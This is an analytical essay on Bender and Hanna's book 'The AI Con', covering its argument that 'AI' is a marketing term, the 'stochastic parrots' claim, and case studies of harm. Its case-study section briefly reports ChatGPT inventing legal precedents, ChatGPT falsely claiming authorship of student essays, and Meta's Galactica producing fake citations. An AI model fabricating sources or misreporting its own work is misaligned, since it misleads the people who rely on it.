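# "The AI Con" by Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna: the argument that AI is a marketing con

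## The book and its claim that "AI" is a marketing term

*The AI Con* is a 2025 book by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They argue that companies use the words "artificial intelligence" to sell many unrelated kinds of automation as one humanlike technology, and that a few firms and investors profit from the confusion. Harper published the book in the United States on 13 May, and The Bodley Head published it in Britain nine days later. Bender is a professor at the University of Washington and was already known for calling language models "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper. Hanna once worked on Google's Ethical AI team and is now director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded.

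The book grew out of a podcast that began with a group chat. As Bender and Hanna tell it, they met online in 2020 and worked together on papers about the field's poor evaluation and data handling. In April 2022 they were discussing with Gebru and another AI researcher, Margaret Mitchell, how to answer hype that was too long to address in a thread of tweets. Mitchell suggested the format of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a TV show whose characters heckle bad science fiction films. A few months later Bender chose an hour-long article by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google on whether machines can learn to behave. She and Hanna livestreamed a hostile reading of it, which they expected to finish in an hour but continued in a second and a third session. The livestreams became the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*.

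The book continues the heckling, suggesting replacements for "AI" that include "mathy maths" and "a racist pile of linear algebra". It describes the technology as of late 2024, when Bender and Hanna wrote it. Its seven chapters cover hype in general; the idea of thinking machines; work; social services; art, journalism and science; the dispute between AI optimists and those who predict doom; and what to do.

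Reviewers disagreed about the book. The *Reviews* page of the authors' website collects praise from the Guardian, Nature and Library Journal. It also includes a more guarded assessment from New Scientist, whose reviewer found many of the arguments about harm correct even if AI systems are more powerful than the authors suggest. The lawyer Jerry Lawson, in LLRX's *Book Review* (July 2025), called the book "a polemic disguised as analysis", and the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *"The AI Con" Con*, thought nearly everything in it was misleading or badly reasoned.

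### Hype, con, and the argument from the label

Bender and Hanna define hype as exaggerating the importance of a person, product or technique that people are told they must buy or invest in early or miss out. Their example of ordinary hype is Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, hoarse and sweating on stage in 1999, getting a hall full of programmers to chant "developers" with him. AI hype also relies on the fear of missing out. Managers hear that competitors will overtake them, and teachers hear that their students will be unfit for the job market. Unlike Ballmer's hype, AI hype also draws on an old fantasy about sentient machines.

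Bender and Hanna define a con as "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". In the con they call "AI hype", the goods are cheap imitations of services that people used to perform, which the sellers make out of other people's creative work, personal data and labor.

The label itself does part of the work, they say: "'AI' is a marketing term." The argument has four steps.

1. The label covers no coherent set of technologies.
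2. Sellers apply it when they stand to profit from a supposed likeness between their product and a human being.
3. Putting many products under one label makes each of them look more intelligent than it would alone.
4. So anyone who wants to think clearly should speak of automation, and ask exactly which task the machine is taking over.

Asking that question, they find five types of automation.

| Type | What the software does | An example from the book |
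|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Makes or recommends a consequential choice about someone | Setting bail, screening résumés |
| Classification | Sorts inputs into categories | Matching security footage to driver's license photos |
| Recommendation | Picks what to show a person from past behavior, theirs or that of similar people | Movie suggestions on Netflix |
| Transcription and translation | Converts information from one format to another | Speech to text, reading license plates |
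| Text and image generation | Produces text or pictures from a written prompt | ChatGPT, DALL-E |

The claim about lumping is psychological. People can hardly help imagining a mind behind fluent text, so a chatbot makes everything else called "AI" seem more like it has a mind, even the sharpening tool in a photo app. Someone who has got used to that idea may then accept a machine that decides who receives benefits. Some evidence supports part of this. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Nanna Inie, who studies computing at the IT University of Copenhagen, cite research in which people associated more competence with "artificial intelligence" than with "decision support systems" or even "machine learning". So the label does make a product sound more competent, but comparing labels can't show whether that impression comes from chatbots or carries over to welfare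 software.

Bender and Hanna write that sellers want buyers to think the technology can do things that "in fact, intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". Their account of the label's purpose thus assumes that machines cannot do these things, which their critics dispute. Someone who thinks software can show judgment could agree that "AI" is a sales term and still deny that it misleads anyone.

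### From Dartmouth to the auction

Bender and Hanna argue that AI was a sales term from the start. The mathematician John McCarthy coined it for a two-month workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By their account, he needed one name for people working on quite different things, and he wanted to keep out Norbert Wiener, the founder of the neighboring field of cybernetics, because the two didn't get on. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry for an Oxford reference work, Bender (2026) adds that the phrase first appeared in a grant proposal. McCarthy and his three co-applicants planned to study programming languages, neural networks, self-improving machines and more. They tied these topics together with the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender complains that calling this a conjecture spared them from having to defend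 it or define its terms.

In *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, the science writer James Gleick (2025) reads the same proposal more kindly. He agrees with most of the book's claims about hype but objects that the term "used to mean something". In 1955 it meant the study of whether machines could use language, handle abstract concepts and be creative in some way. Gleick seems right on this narrow point. A grant proposal is a sales pitch, but this one named a goal, and a goal can be definite even if the methods for reaching it have little in common. "Cancer research", for example, covers the work of both surgeons and statisticians and is still a coherent phrase. But the proposal included no test of whether a given product had reached the goal, and people now use the name to sell products. Gleick's example is a Samsung "Bespoke AI" vacuum cleaner,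 which alerts its owner to incoming phone calls but needs the owner's help to find dirt.

ELIZA was a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. It ran on a short set of rules. Some swapped the pronouns in whatever the user typed and added a stock phrase, so "You hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you?" Others responded to keywords. If the user wrote "everybody", the program could respond with a question about who in particular. Weizenbaum had it play a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects the patient's statements back, because a program can play that role without any knowledge of the world. He expected that anyone who saw the rules would realize the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, and professional psychologists got excited about using it to widen access to therapy. Researchers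 now call this readiness to see a mind in fluent software the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum criticized AI for the rest of his life.

Funders lost patience more than once. Bender dates the first big cuts to two official reports, an American one in 1966 and a British one in 1973, which both found great enthusiasm and lackluster results. People in the field call these periods of reduced funding AI winters. During the last one, which ran until the 2010s, companies that sold speech synthesis, machine translation or robotics did not label them "AI". This is Bender and Hanna's best evidence that "AI" is a marketing term, because machine translation was the same sort of thing before and after the label returned along with the funding.

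Bender and Hanna date the end of the AI winter to December 2012, when the researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students secretly auctioned their company, DNNresearch, during the NeurIPS conference near Lake Tahoe. The company had no product, and its website showed only its name. Microsoft, Google, DeepMind and the Chinese search company Baidu all bid, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and chose Google. Attendance at NeurIPS grew from 1,676 that year to 13,000 in 2019.

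The story of DNNresearch is evidence both for and against the book's claim. The company did have a 2012 paper by Hinton and his students, which Bender herself treats as a turning point because it showed that large neural networks could make use of a huge collection of labeled images. The technical result came before the money. The phrase "always a marketing term" also doesn't fit the AI winters very well. Companies dropped the name when it stopped selling. Scientists would have found a better one if they had only wanted a sales term, but they kept it, and two of their main AI conferences have run since 1969 and 1980.

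### Calculators, spell-checkers, and a word without a definition

Bender and Hanna point out that calculators beat everyone at arithmetic, yet nobody sells them as AI. They take this to show that the label depends on a claim that the machine is like a human, regardless of how capable it is.

A duller explanation is that "AI" covers too many different technologies. *AI Snake Oil*, a skeptical book published in September 2024 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, starts from much the same complaint as *The AI Con*. In an excerpt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bikes, trucks and rockets. People argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment, with one side thinking of bikes and the other of trucks, and fraudsters benefit from the confusion. But Narayanan and Kapoor also offer criteria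 for what counts as AI, which Bender quotes in order to dispute them. The criteria are whether a person would need training or creative effort to do the task, whether the system's behavior emerged from examples or a search rather than being coded directly by the developer, and whether the system acts with some autonomy and adapts to its surroundings. A calculator fails the last two, so the criteria exclude it without relying on a theory of marketing.

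The two accounts differ in other cases. ELIZA's author wrote its behavior directly into the code, yet every history of AI includes it, and Samsung probably chose its vacuum cleaner's name for marketing reasons. Those cases favor Bender and Hanna. Bender contrasts the technical criteria with a proposal by the researcher Ali Alkhatib, who defines AI as an ideological project that shifts authority from individuals to central powers. That may describe what some agencies do with software, but it is hard to apply as a definition because it would include a spreadsheet that strips people of their benefits and exclude a spell-checker.

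Bender and Hanna approve of spell-checkers and of image software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need most scrutiny, because such tools have a narrow scope, thorough testing and suitable training data. Those are good reasons, and they don't depend on the label, since calling a radiology program "AI" doesn't make it worse. The argument that "AI" is a marketing term can therefore give buyers reason to question how they form their expectations, but it can't show that any particular product fails to meet them.

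Their replacement word, "automation", has its own scope problem because it is broader than "AI" and covers even dishwashers. Any clarity therefore comes from the question about the task. In a June 2026 guide, excerpted by the podcast Voices of VR, Bender and Inie recommend the narrower term "probabilistic automation". This is more precise, but it identifies the systems by how they work, which suggests that they do have something in common.

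Bender's encyclopedia entry deliberately leaves artificial intelligence undefined, though other reference works define it. Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, an entry for an encyclopedia of anthropology, defines it as the simulation of human intelligence by machines for tasks that typically require human cognition. Bender asks of definitions like this whether a system qualifies once it can do something that only people used to do, or only when it can do everything people do.

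Bentham's Bulldog finds this objection silly. He writes that virtually no word has a precise definition, and that "a computer that performs cognitive tasks similar to those of humans" will do for AI. When Bender and Hanna make the same complaint about "general intelligence", he answers that explosions are hard to define too, yet things explode, and that no murderer walks free because people disagree about what murder is. He is right that a word can have clear cases even if its boundaries are vague. But his own definition includes calculators, and he doesn't address the commercial point that companies can profit from having their products counted as AI, which has no parallel in the case of explosions. By the book's figures, nearly half of all venture capital investment in the second quarter of 2024 went to AI and machine learning companies, so a lot of money can depend on what counts as AI.

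### One model, many tasks

Bender lists what people call AI: programs that predict the shape of proteins, play chess or Go, translate, recommend, match faces, and generate text. In a January 2026 article, she writes that salespeople would like us to think one thing does all this, whereas "these are all separate systems", each built for its own purpose, even where they share components. This first step of the argument is hardest to defend for a kind of product that it barely discusses.

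That is true of much of the list. A protein-folding program can't translate text, for example. But her list also separates translating between languages from producing text in reply to any query, and by 2026 a single general-purpose model does both. The same model writes working software and proves new theorems, two of the abilities that Bentham's Bulldog cites against the book. It also fits nearly all of the five types of automation. An office could use one model to screen résumés, sort mail by subject, suggest further reading, translate a contract and draft the reply. The five types classify the jobs that people give to machines. That classification is useful, and "what exactly are you automating?" is still a good question to ask a vendor, but it no longer follows that each type of job uses a different technology.

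Bender's own discussion of generality has the same gap. She distinguishes three senses in which researchers use the idea. The first is that a system works on data its developers never used. The second is that an algorithm suits many kinds of training data, though each system trained with it remains a specialist. The third is that an algorithm learns as flexibly as people do, which she considers a harmful goal. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, fits none of these senses well. It is one trained system that people use for thousands of tasks, and accepting this doesn't require believing that it learns the way a child does.

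In a footnote, she suggests in reply that such a model only captures how word forms are distributed in text, and that people then read "reasoning" into the output. On that view the model has a single purpose, producing likely text, which includes translations, code and proofs. This is a serious position, but it abandons the claim about separate systems, because it treats them as one reasonably coherent technology that its sellers describe wrongly. The argument is also less convincing for proofs than for conversation, since another program can check a formal proof line by line without a human reader who might imagine a mind behind it.

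Bender grants outright that "AI" names a research field, with its own conferences and journals. She describes it as a collection of problems, including image processing, planning and theorem proving, or alternatively as a search for methods that work across all of them. This concedes less than it seems to, because a field can exist without achieving its goal, as alchemists did not succeed in making gold. Still, if the field was looking for general methods, a model that both translates and proves theorems is at least a partial success, and "marketing term" is a poor description of the field's name.

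### The authors' own lumping

In his LLRX review, Lawson argues that Bender and Hanna make the mistake they criticize by lumping older predictive systems, such as credit scoring and facial recognition, with newer generative ones. He says critics have known the older systems' faults for years, and that those faults reveal little about ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI is a jumble of technologies but draw the opposite lesson, that each kind should be judged separately. "The underlying technologies often have nothing to do with each other," Kapoor told Princeton Engineering, and he added that generative AI had made huge advances over the past decade. Lawson prefers their book for that balance and its technical depth.

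Bender and Hanna say early on that by "AI" they will mean whatever people sell as AI. That is fair for a book about selling, because if one label is used to sell many products, all of them are relevant to whether the label misleads. But it doesn't justify using the whole range of products to support a verdict on one of them, as they do. Their introduction puts lawyers who trusted ChatGPT next to the 2020 formula that assigned British students their exam grades partly from their schools' past results. The formula may well have been unjust, but it doesn't show what a language model can do. Bender and Hanna call it an algorithm and don't mention anyone selling it as AI. A reader who followed their advice and asked what each system automates would treat the two cases separately.

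### Does a con need a con man?

A con ordinarily involves deceit, but Bender and Hanna allow that some sellers "seem to believe their own marketing", adding that what matters is that they can sell it that way. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, an October 2025 interview, Bender similarly said that some managers who pass hype on to their staff find it a handy excuse for layoffs, while others believe it. Concern about self-deception in the field is old. Bender and Inie quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a researcher who names a piece of his program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".

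ELIZA is the clearest case. Weizenbaum explained how the trick worked and was appalled when people fell for it anyway. More recently, the science writer John Horgan (2026), in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, looks back on an old column in which he disparaged himself as a sort of ChatGPT, and concludes that this kind of talk "aids and abets the AI con". He did so unknowingly, though abetting a fraud usually involves intent.

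Bender and Hanna seem to use "con" in two senses. The first is structural: a few companies gain when the public overrates their products, and buyers end up with something worse than they had, regardless of what anyone at the company sincerely thinks. The second is an accusation of deceit. The book refers to "con men" and a "ruse" to keep the public distracted, and Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports that Bender told National Geographic that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money." Proving the accusation would require knowing what particular sellers believed when they made particular promises, and the admission that some of them believe their own marketing makes it harder to prove.

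The structural version is easier to defend, and probably the one to judge the book by. But if the sellers' state of mind doesn't matter, whether something is a con depends entirely on whether buyers get what they were promised. A company that promises a machine that can translate, and delivers one, isn't running a con in this sense, however rich it gets and whatever it calls the machine.

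## The claim that chatbots are "stochastic parrots"

Bender and Hanna argue that chatbots can't do what their sellers promise, because a chatbot understands nothing it produces. In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, they call ChatGPT "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete". Their term for such programs is "synthetic text extruding machines". The reasoning behind both phrases comes from two papers that Bender co-wrote before ChatGPT existed.

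### How a language model learns

Gleick traces text prediction to a parlor game. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon picked a passage from a book of detective stories and had his wife, Betty, guess it letter by letter, correcting her when she was wrong. She got 69 percent of the letters right, because she knew the usual patterns of English.

A language model plays the same game with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training goes roughly like this:

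1. Developers collect a huge amount of text and cut it into tokens.
2. The model receives a stretch of that text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its internal numbers, called parameters, start out random, so its first guesses are worthless.
3. The training program looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.
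4. The program nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, then repeats the process with more text.

The finished model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text. Developers usually add a stage in which people mark answers as good or bad, then adjust the model to produce more of what people liked. Nobody shows the model what a word refers to during any of the four steps.

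### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates that gap with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. They find telegraphs left by earlier visitors and type messages to each other over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and in time learns to predict B's replies accurately. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A as if it were B.

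O can make small talk, because that only requires coherent text. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks for B's suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that, and A may well accept it. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O can't help, and A would realize she isn't talking to B if she lived long enough to notice.

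Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding means working out *i* from *e*. The intention concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open or an abstract thing like a bank account. O has seen many expressions but has never had access to an intention.

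The story resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. Searle stipulated that the answers were as good as a real speaker's, so his story implies nothing about how a system will behave. Bender and Koller, however, predict that a system that learned only from form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". In December 2019 they tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and one of its replies was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Current chatbots give sensible advice. Pointing out that the web has pages about bears and the cable didn't would not defend the prediction, because those pages are only more form, and Bender and Koller wrote that the amount of form makes no difference.

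### The parrot paper and the dispute at Google

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the argument its name. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the coherence, much as ELIZA's users did, by imagining who wrote the text and what that person wants, even when no such person exists.

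Most of the paper is about other dangers of making models larger. It cites an estimate that one especially elaborate training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Text from the internet overrepresents young people and rich countries, and it includes plenty of abuse. Developers collect so much text that nobody can document what it contains. Extremists could use a model to fill a recruitment forum with imaginary sympathizers. Mistakes in fluent text can also do harm, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Few of these warnings depend on the parrot claim, because even if a model understood every word, training it would still take electricity and the data would still be skewed.

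Sánchez García and Gasser, in *Stochastic Parrots*, date the paper's submission to October 2020. According to Weil's *You Are Not a Parrot* (2023), Google first approved the paper, then withdrew its approval and told its employees to take their names off. Gebru refused and lost her job that December. Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with her, signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and lost hers in February 2021. Both women call this retaliation, while Google maintained that Gebru had resigned and that Mitchell had broken its security rules. Bender's lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021), credit Mitchell under her real name, along with three co-authors missing from the printed paper. The dispute helped make the phrase famous and is fair evidence about how a company handles criticism, but it has no bearing on whether models understand anything.

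### The argument and the "so r u" reply

Put together, the two papers give the book this argument:

1. Language models learn from form alone.
2. Meaning links form to the world and to speakers' intentions.
3. Nobody can recover that link from form alone.
4. Readers supply the meaning themselves, out of habit.
5. So the understanding that people see in a chatbot is an illusion.

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, disputes the definition of meaning. He has proposed that a word's meaning is "simply a description of the contexts in which it appears", and he told Weil that requiring words to refer to things is a narrow, old-fashioned position. On his definition, predicting text teaches meaning directly, and the octopus knows a good deal about what "coconut" means. Bender and Koller reply that "meaning is use", a slogan often attributed to Wittgenstein, refers to what people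 do with words in the world, not to where the words occur in a text. I think this part of the disagreement is mostly about how to use the word "meaning".

 Someone who calls the contexts "meaning" still has to show that knowing them helps with the bear.

Four days after ChatGPT came out in 2022, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender told Weil that people who talk this way want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they "devalue" human beings to match them. Bentham's Bulldog finds this evasive. He argues that neurons also work by association, so the "autocomplete" argument would show that people don't understand anything either. When the writer Robert Wright raised a similar point about consciousness, Bender replied that she doesn't converse with people "who don't posit my humanity as an axiom of the conversation".

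That explains why she won't have the conversation, but it doesn't show that Altman is wrong. The octopus paper's better answer is that children don't learn from form alone. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Toddlers picked up a new word from someone attending to the same object as them, but not from a voice behind a screen. So people don't satisfy the argument's first premise, and the tweet is wrong about how they learn. Bentham's Bulldog still has a narrower point, that describing a system's basic mechanism can't by itself show that the system understands nothing.

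### Raju's arithmetic

The physicist Suvrat Raju (2025), in *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science*, accepts much of the book's case against the industry but not its account of language models. Modern models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 (10^5) tokens, so there are more than 10^30 possible six-token sequences. That is far more than the number of sentences people have ever written in all languages. He concludes that a model that responds sensibly to long inputs can't be repeating what it has memorized.

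Most of those sequences are gibberish, so the figure exaggerates how many a model has to handle. The conclusion still holds, because a training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most about 10^13 six-token stretches, and a prompt of a few hundred words is almost certain to be new. This counts against Bender and Koller's claim that an octopus without access to meaning would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up its impersonation.

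It doesn't refute the rest of their argument. "Stitching together" allows for new sentences, even though the word "parrot" suggests repetition, and even a phone's autocomplete can produce a sentence nobody has typed before. The octopus also generalizes when it treats coconuts like mangos. Raju still needs to show that models cope with new inputs because they have built "some efficient internal representation of language and the world", and he turns to board games to do so.

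### Chess and Othello

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a small language model on the moves of 200,000 chess games. Each move was written as a pair of squares, so "f1b5" records that a piece moved from f1 to b5 but not that it was a bishop. The researchers then gave the model the first 51 to 100 moves of games it had never seen, plus the square from which the next piece moved. Its top prediction for the destination was legal 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when it was trained on 15,000 games. They tested only the model's outputs and didn't examine its internal workings.

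In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a network trained on Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs by trapping them in a line. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and to rule out memorization, they trained another copy without the games that began with one of them, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02 percent.

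They then trained probes, which are small separate networks, to identify from the first network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for probes of an untrained network. But a probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers altered the activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite color, and checked which moves the network now predicted. The new predictions matched the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

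This is a problem for the claim that nothing beyond form can be learned from form. Bender and Koller say that a network's internal representations aren't meanings because they lack interpretations, which are roughly ways to test them for truth against a model of the world. Li and colleagues had such a test, and the network's internal board passed it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models and present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. Their models almost never made an illegal move when trained on all the random games. But after training on real tournament games, every model failed more than 20 percent of the time when it had to produce two moves in a row.

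Bender's side can reply that in Othello the list of moves completely determines the board, and a short program can compute the board from the moves. Writing about coconuts, however much there is, doesn't determine the coconuts like this, and random moves express no one's intentions. So the experiments show that a network can recover a hidden world from form when the form determines that world, but not how far ordinary text does so.

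Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a further reason for caution in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions well, even in solar systems it had never seen. Then they trained it briefly to output the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics. Instead, its outputs implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems. They also found that Othello networks given a new task tended to rely on which next moves were legal rather than on the board itself. So a network can represent the board in a way that a probe can read, yet fail to use it when the task changes. None of these networks is a chatbot, so the results on both sides apply to chatbots only loosely.

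### Learning from more than text

Bender and Koller restricted their argument to systems that learn only by predicting strings of text. They granted that a learner might acquire some meaning from text combined with photographs, or from conversations with signs of whether each exchange succeeded. They also granted that a learner could conceivably learn what programs mean from public code if it were equipped to recognize the code's unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs.

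Developers now train chatbots in several of these ways. They use images as well as text, and they use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each answer. The score can come from a human rater or a check on whether the model's code runs correctly. Bentham's Bulldog complains that the book discusses only the prediction stage. He is right to object, because the premise about form alone is no longer true of the products people use.

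The models haven't necessarily learned meaning from this training. A rater's approval shows that an answer pleased someone, not that it is true. But it takes experiments to find out how much a model has learned from pictures and scores, and an argument about what text alone can never teach doesn't answer that question.

### From "does not understand" to "do not rely on it"

Bender and Hanna want readers to stop using chatbots for advice, but chatbots' lack of understanding supports that conclusion only if it makes their answers bad. Critics object that the argument confuses process with outcome. A thermometer understands nothing about fever, but doctors rely on it because people have checked its readings. Bentham's Bulldog makes the related point that patterns learned for predicting text can be useful for other things, just as abilities that evolved for passing on genes also let people do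 calculus.

Bender and Koller came close to this problem. By 2020 some programs could learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs ever matched ordinary translation software, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. They answered that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. This answer preserves the theory but removes its predictions, because if every task a model masters turns out not to have needed understanding, a lack of understanding gives no reason to expect failure at the next task.

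The part of the argument that holds up is about checking. How a text was produced matters most when the reader can't easily judge the result, and fluent text lacks the clumsiness that used to warn people of a bad translation or an ignorant writer. The 2021 paper adds that no one is accountable for the truth of what a chatbot produces unless the organization that runs it accepts that responsibility. Someone who asks for medical advice and can't assess the answer has good reason to care about both problems. But these reasons for checking and liability would also apply to an unreliable machine that understood every word.

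### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to judge a result separately from the process that produced it, because a program can check the result. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is hard to do even slightly better than standard methods. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, along with a version for the proof checker Lean, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

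A new construction is hard to reconcile with "haphazardly stitching together" old sequences. But the proofs don't settle whether the models understand mathematics. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. By that definition, a proof is pure form. A defender of the octopus argument could say that the models have become extremely good at the one human activity that consists of manipulating symbols.

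Bender and Koller's own paper makes this defense difficult. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got answers that included seven, six and ten. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", because it required interpreting language in "the world of arithmetic". If arithmetic does require contact with such a world, a system that proves deep theorems presumably has that contact. If arithmetic doesn't require it, they were wrong about what text prediction can't do. They could fairly reply that the systems of 2026 aren't pure language models, but then their argument doesn't apply to those systems.

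Mathematicians disagree about how much a result is worth without understanding. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to increase public understanding whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. The two views are compatible, since people can learn from a proof whether or not the machine that found it understands it. Everyday use also goes less smoothly than the famous results. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, finds models useful for trying to prove things but says they need "considerable supervision". He has two or three other models look for faults in a promising argument, then reads it critically himself.

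I found no response from Bender or Hanna to these proofs, but Bender and Mitchell each published an update on the parrot paper in 2026, according to Salvaggio's *🎯🦜* (2026).

### Easy questions, asked twice

A test of much easier questions better supports the book's warning about reliance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some AI model had gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86 percent.

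Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. In 2020 Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on plenty of text and plenty of unlabeled photos, but nothing connecting the two. They argued that it had no way to learn to answer a question such as how many of the dogs in a photo are jumping. Models trained on pictures paired with text now get most such questions right, but their most common errors are still in connecting words to what a picture shows. That fits the idea that linking words to the world is the hard part, but not the claim that models have no such link. For a user, the gap between 97 and 86 percent matters more than either theory. Someone who tries a chatbot once will probably see it succeed, while an office that sends it the same kind of request all day will also see it fail.

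## The case studies: work, social services, art, journalism and science

Much of *The AI Con* is about people who relied on automated systems and were harmed. Bender and Hanna say the first cases, in Chapter 1, share a pattern in which someone oversold a system, people used it as advertised, and then they or others got hurt. They admit that some stories don't fit, but add that the harm in those is mostly "either diffuse or undocumented". This makes the pattern hard to refute, because a case without a visible victim can always count as one whose victim nobody has found yet. Checking each case separately for overselling, reliance and harm is more useful.

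### Overselling, reliance and harm

In 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz, whose client was suing an airline, filed a brief that cited precedents from ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers couldn't find some of them. When the judge asked for the cases, Schwartz handed in excerpts instead of full opinions, and he eventually admitted that he had trusted the program. The court sanctioned and fined him and his co-counsel.

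The reliance and the harm are clear in this case. The overselling is less clear because Bender and Hanna don't quote anyone who told Schwartz that ChatGPT could do legal research. In his LLRX review, Lawson objects to blaming AI for mistakes like this, writing that people don't blame the car when an untrained driver crashes it. But anyone could sign up for ChatGPT, while drivers need a license. Lawson also concedes that hype leads unqualified people to overreach, which is most of what Bender and Hanna need to show in this case.

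In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text, and advertised that it could summarize papers, solve math problems and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists around the world shared examples of its fake citations and of abusive text it had written in an academic style, and the demo lasted three days. Meta clearly oversold the model, but harm is harder to find, because the scientists spotted the fabrications at once and Bender and Hanna don't name anyone who acted on them.

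Of these cases, the formula that graded British A-level students in August 2020 fits the label "con" worst. It stood in for school-leaving exams that they couldn't take because of the pandemic. Hundreds protested outside the prime minister's residence, and teachers' assessments replaced the formula's grades. Thousands of students had a real grievance, but the case has no seller, and the students never chose to rely on the formula. Crane, who reviewed the book for the socialist site Counterfire, treats the protests as resistance to discrimination through technology, which describes the case better than "con" does.

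Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is probably the case that best fits the book's argument, because the promise is in the name. A Tesla employee died after he switched it on and the car ran off the road. In November 2022, within hours of Elon Musk announcing that the feature was available, a Tesla using it was in an eight-car crash on the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland. Detroit police showed the same kind of trust in January 2020, when they arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters. A search of 49 million photos had matched his driver's license to footage of a theft that someone else had committed. Three years later, another false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. At Texas A&M, Jared Mumm asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, believed the answer, and gave the whole class incomplete grades.

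Some of the worst harm the chapter describes comes from software that does what its users want. Apps that "undress" people in photos let high school students make fake pornography of their classmates. In Gaza, Bender and Hanna write, the Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to expand its range of targets, and a former officer spoke of a "mass assassination factory". These harms are reasons to restrict a technology, but they don't come from its failure to do what its sellers promised.

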